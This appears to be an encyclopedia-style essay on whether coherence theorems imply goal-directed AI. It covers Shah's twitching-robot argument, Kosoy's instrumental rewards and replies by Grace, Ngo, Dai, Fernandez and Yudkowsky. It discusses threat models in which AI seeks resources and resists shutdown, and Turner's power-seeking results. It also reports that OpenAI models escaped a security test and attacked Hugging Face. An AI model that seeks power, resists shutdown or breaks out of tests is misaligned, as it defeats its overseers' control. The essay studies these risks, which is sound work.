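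Kosoy gives a more principled account of states in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from now on, for every way it could act. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart are therefore the same state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each state. It must be continuous, and its value for a random mixture of two states must be the corresponding average of their values, for much the same reason that the value of a gamble is an average. Kosoy proves that for every such function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began.

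The agent doesn't have to see the reward as it arrives. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and pulls levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look in, but doing so wrecks whatever is there. The agent therefore has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, and the paperclips count even though it can't see them.

Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the observed history as well as the state, and notes that for any policy, it is easy to construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal, whatever the agent's prior beliefs. Being optimal for a purely instrumental reward seems to be a stronger condition, though we still have to exclude constant rewards, which make every policy optimal. Suppose that by noon nobody at the market remembers the morning's trades and there are no receipts. No experiment could distinguish the trader's situation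 from that of someone who kept the apple and lost three cents, so both have the same instrumental reward from then on.

The advantage of this standard over Broome's is that nobody needs to judge which differences are worth caring about. An analyst can't label an apple "the one I got for a banana" unless some test could detect the label. The disadvantage is that an instrumental reward may depend on trivial detectable differences, such as a scratch on a coin. The standard also excludes some sensible goals. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that should step in front of a bullet if this gives its client a chance to escape. If all the robot's observations after its destruction are the same, its reward can't depend on whether the client escaped.

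The reasons for any such restriction come from outside the axioms. Filipović prefers to describe outcomes as goods that people can exchange, because decision theory then bears on practical choices, and accepts that transitivity is then not a universal requirement. For predicting the trader, the best reason is the ordinary knowledge that people at markets want fruit and money and seldom care about the exact sequence of swaps. Competition might supply another reason. If traders who lose money have to leave the market, those who remain will mostly behave as if they cared about what they own, whatever utility function over histories could be written for those who left. That pressure may be weak among people, since a review that Filipović cites, covering more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, found no evidence that anybody had pumped them for money.

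## The twitching robot: what the construction shows about goals

A random number generator drives a robot's motors, so the robot twitches. It does nothing to ensure that it can keep twitching, but its history is optimal under the indicator utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. In the best-known use of the construction, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used such a robot to argue against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must have goals.

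### From intelligence to goals

Shah attacks an argument that goes roughly like this. Suppose people build a machine much more intelligent than themselves. They won't catch it giving things up for nothing, because if they could notice the mistake, so could the machine. It will therefore look to them like an expected utility maximizer, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Such maximizers gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any aim, so the machine is dangerous.

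Shah's objection has two premises. Any behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function, and some behavior isn't goal-directed. So maximizing the expectation of some utility function doesn't imply goal-directed behavior. Shah leaves the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition, so the second premise depends on three clear cases: the twitching robot, an agent that always takes the option labeled "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Each fits some utility function, and none is obviously exploitable.

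For the first premise, Shah uses a version of Dewey's construction that awards one point for every action the policy would take. Shah assumed an agent that never stops acting, but one of Leike's co-authors on the reward-modeling proposal noticed that the construction can fail if the agent can stop early. Suppose a robot has ten steps, and its policy is to twitch twice and then switch itself off. Following the policy earns 3 points. If the robot instead stayed on at the third step and followed its policy for the remaining seven, it would earn 2 + 0 + 7 = 9. The remedy is to award nothing after the first departure from the policy, which reduces the score for staying on to 2.

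A commenter worried that the robot might seize resources so that it would never break down and have to stop twitching. That describes a machine that *tries* to maximize its twitching, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent one would be a threat. The robot on the workbench is different. If its motor burns out, it stays broken, and the utility function that fits it gives one to breaking down at that exact moment. (A robot with truly random twitches can only tie for best, like the agent that tossed a coin, but a tie is enough for the first premise.)

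To show that something intelligent could behave this way, Shah imagines a machine that contains an excellent predictor of the world whose output never reaches the motors. Shah says that nobody would build one, but that this is a fact about people and is irrelevant to the theorem.

### Danger and the theorem

Shah disputes only the step from intelligence to goals and doesn't infer that AI is safe. The post leaves open whether people will build goal-directed machines for other reasons, and Shah wrote in a later comment that they probably will. Shah also expects a machine with an explicit utility function inside it to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Since some expected utility maximizers have no goals, Shah suggests that people could try to build useful AI of that kind.

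Shah makes a similar point about the warning that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns one to acceptable histories and zero to all others, but mistakenly assigns one to a history in which Shah stubs a toe. This error would result in a sore toe, not a catastrophe. The warning is plausible for errors about broad questions, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but utility functions that go wrong in this way already describe goals.

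In another comment, Shah argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a world without chance, where the machine can predict everything. But most of the theorem's axioms concern gambles. Without gambles, little is left except transitivity, and it would be strange if transitivity alone implied a catastrophe. Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs to choose between, but a ranked list of 1,000 entries covers all of them if the choices are transitive. Gambles add infinitely many more pairs, and the theorem reduces these to 1,000 numbers. Those numbers can be anything, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the machine ranks a world without people first or last.

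### Agents that already have goals

Kosoy reviewed the post and accepted its central claim, but doubted that Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah had linked to, ever meant the opposite. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximization is the right way to model it. Kosoy added that even this claim has little content unless something restricts the utility function, as instrumental rewards do, and concluded that theorists should look for better assumptions. Shah has similarly described the theorems as accounts of how a goal-directed agent should think.

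They disagreed more about what to build. Kosoy argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that producing such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah replied that planning doesn't require a drive for resources, citing Google Maps. Kosoy thought this example irrelevant because Google Maps works only within a model its designers supplied, whereas a planner that learned about the world largely from scratch would discover that resources are useful.

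Another reviewer complained that Shah's slogan about all behavior was misleading. To apply a coherence theorem, one first has to specify what counts as a resource or an outcome, and trivial choices give trivial results. For a bacterium searching for food, the sensible choices are obvious, and the theorem then yields claims that an experiment could refute. Shah agreed about bacteria, but was objecting to an abstract argument that relies on only one fact about a machine, that it is intelligent.

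The same reviewer thought that the construction works less well if we specify everything the system would do in other circumstances. Shah also agreed with this, perhaps too readily, since Dewey's indicator already covers what a deterministic agent would do in every situation. Counterfactual behavior becomes informative once something else limits the utility function, such as a rule that a meal counts as the same outcome whichever way the bacterium swam to reach it.

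The co-author who noticed the problem with early stopping also appealed to physics. A policy that is effectively random needs a table with a separate entry for every possible history. If the agent receives one on-or-off signal per step, the table for 300 steps has about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This is a good objection to Shah's third example, the agent with a randomly generated policy, but it doesn't affect the other two, because a random number generator needs few resources and "always take option A" is a very short program. So physical limits rule out most policies, but some of the remaining ones aren't goal-directed.

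### The best way to predict it

In 2019 Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed a connection. Being able to describe the robot as maximizing expected utility shows nothing unless that description is the best way to predict the robot. As with the two-headed coin, it isn't, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and picks the movement the robot's indicator favors, and it predicts just as well. Most people would, however, predict a chess program better by asking which move helps it win than by tracing its code by hand.

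Fernandez therefore suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. "Best" could mean the least effort for a particular observer or the shortest program. The second definition resembles the comparison Orseau and colleagues made between agents and devices. Fernandez expects most systems that pass this test to seek computing power and protect themselves.

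Shah answered that this proves too much. Many people who don't understand laptops predict them best by supposing that they want things, but laptops don't threaten to take over the world. Fernandez replied that the definition should also cover mice, which have goals and aren't dangerous, and that the danger grows with the optimization power of the system in the observer's best model. The laptop seems to be a problem for the version about effort, which depends on what the observer knows, but less of a problem for the version about program length.

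Fernandez also makes the less plausible claim that an agent would want more computing power and try to stay switched on if its goal were an extremely specific description of the world that the twitches produced. That could be true if the description covers only the world's final state. But if it covers the whole history, a robot that acquires a computer has already departed from it.

### Coherence over time

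Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Shah in 2019 and also doubted that "coherent" has any useful meaning for real behavior. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, between hypothetical gambles with known probabilities. Real behavior is a series of choices by an agent with uncertain beliefs, so applying the term to it requires extending the definition.

If preferences are over whole histories, any behavior is coherent, as the trader's was. But preferences over momentary states cannot express some sensible aims. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single moment cannot show whether this happened, because records can disappear or be false.

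Even preferences over states allow any behavior unless one adds more conditions. The agent might be indifferent between all outcomes. It might also have strange beliefs. For example, a robot that wants electricity could believe that only this exact sequence of twitches will produce any. The added conditions must require reasonable beliefs, limit indifference, and group outcomes by features that people consider important. Ngo argues that once these conditions are added, the mathematics no longer supports the claim, and that it would be better to speak of goal-directedness and admit that it's subjective.

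Wei Dai proposed a fix: count two histories as the same outcome if no optimizing process in our part of the universe is likely to care about the difference. Presumably none cares which random order the robot twitched in, so no utility function can rank its exact sequence above all others. This somewhat resembles Broome's requirement, but it depends on what real optimizers care about rather than what it is rational to care about. The fix rules out an indicator function for the exact history, but it still allows one for the whole group of histories that count as the same outcome. Under that function, the robot ties for best with every other robot that twitches aimlessly.

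Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky had written about *sufficiently optimized* agents, which aren't the same as intelligent ones. Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed that a machine could be powerful without being optimized enough to be coherent. He gave a 75 percent probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization. Shah doubted that the distinction changed much, and said that the belief was common enough to need refuting whether or not Yudkowsky held it.

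### A pressure on conflicting preferences

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while a forecast about AI is about probability. Coherence may be compatible with every behavior and still make some much more likely than others.

Her other objection is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. An outsider could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if internally it prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, then both the program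 and the people who made it have a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace guesses that an agent that reformed its preferences would become a less conflicted version of what it already was. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue purchases. Once it has settled, it wastes less and so pushes the world harder in one direction. If this is typical, reform makes agents more goal-directed and seldom turns them into twitching robots.

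According to AI Impacts, this pressure has an effect only if the agent can detect the conflict, faces losses large enough to matter, wants to fix the problem, and can alter its own preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

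In the comments, Shah said that Grace had mistaken which step he was attacking. They then distinguished two steps. The first goes from intelligence to having weak goals, meaning some drive toward something at least some of the time. The second goes from weak goals to pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah's robot example counts against the first step, and the pressure toward coherence applies to the second, so they largely agreed. Rob Bensinger suggested replacing "imply" in Shah's title with "entail", since "imply" can refer to probability in ordinary English. The post is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

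Ngo wasn't satisfied, because nobody had explained what it means for a real machine to have preferences inside it. He compared expected utility to the health points in a video game, which fall when a character takes damage and kill the character at zero. One could prove theorems about health points without learning what health is. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points. Ngo's objection applies to the gym example, which stipulates what the program prefers. In a footnote, Grace suggests identifying preferences partly by the actions they tend to produce, but then the construction could apply again.

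### Training that grades outcomes

The argument started again in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post that it missed how the reasoning works. He began with the trader who pays three cents to go round in a circle. In practice, he said, reinforcement learning grades an AI on later outcomes, so circular strategies score worse, and natural selection does much the same to animals. He argued that training would remove an overwhelming preference for a history full of circular trades, even though one can always imagine an AI with such a preference. As evidence he cited the attack on the company Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models carried out the attack after breaking out of a security test.

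One commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the AI. The second is that if outcomes matter to it and it is competent enough, it will gather resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough without the first. Yudkowsky's remarks about training don't refute this, because they are a reason to believe the first part. The commenter thought it was a good reason, since companies already train AI this way.

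This answer seems correct. Shah had told an earlier critic that the construction's only purpose was to show that some premise, such as "humans will want goal-directed agents", is necessary, and that it is no longer of interest once someone adds one. Yudkowsky had also conceded, in an older article on coherence, that logic alone doesn't prove that all apples have the same utility.

Whether a robot tends to prefer places with more options can depend on whether its utilities are assigned to results or to histories. In a small example, a robot enters either an empty closet or a workshop, then makes one of three movements. In the workshop these produce a chair, a table or a shelf. In the closet they produce nothing. If the four possible results get random utilities, the best one is in the workshop with probability 3/4. If the six possible histories get random utilities instead, the probability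 is 3/6, and the robot has no tendency to prefer the workshop. Alex Turner has proved much more general results about utilities assigned to outcomes. For most ways of rewarding states, an agent that looks far enough ahead tends to steer toward situations that leave more final states within reach. Turner acknowledges that twitching is optimal for some reward functions, but they are unusual.

Part of the 2026 dispute was about the meaning of "coherence arguments". Another commenter accepted the post's reasoning but called its title false, because the phrase can include arguments about training, such as Yudkowsky's. The title's defender replied that people had normally used the phrase for theorems about consistent preferences, and that a prediction about how companies will train AI is a different kind of claim.

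Both sides accept that some utility function fits whatever a system does, and that training on outcomes makes goals more likely. The open question is how completely an AI's preferences will come to concern outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists preferences about outcomes among three points on which he appears to disagree with Yudkowsky. Some other readers doubt Yudkowsky ever claimed that an advanced AI would care only about the future state of the world. The commenter who divided the argument into two parts strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knows of no proof and thinks this gap matters for people trying to make AI safe.

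That commenter imagined a class of teenagers in a pretend stock market who don't care how much play money they finish with. They only want the prices to show their favorite funny numbers for a while, so they leave easy profits to others. The other side replied, as one could about the fruit market, that these students would soon run out of money and more consistent traders would then set the prices. But losing money they never wanted to keep needn't change the students' preferences.
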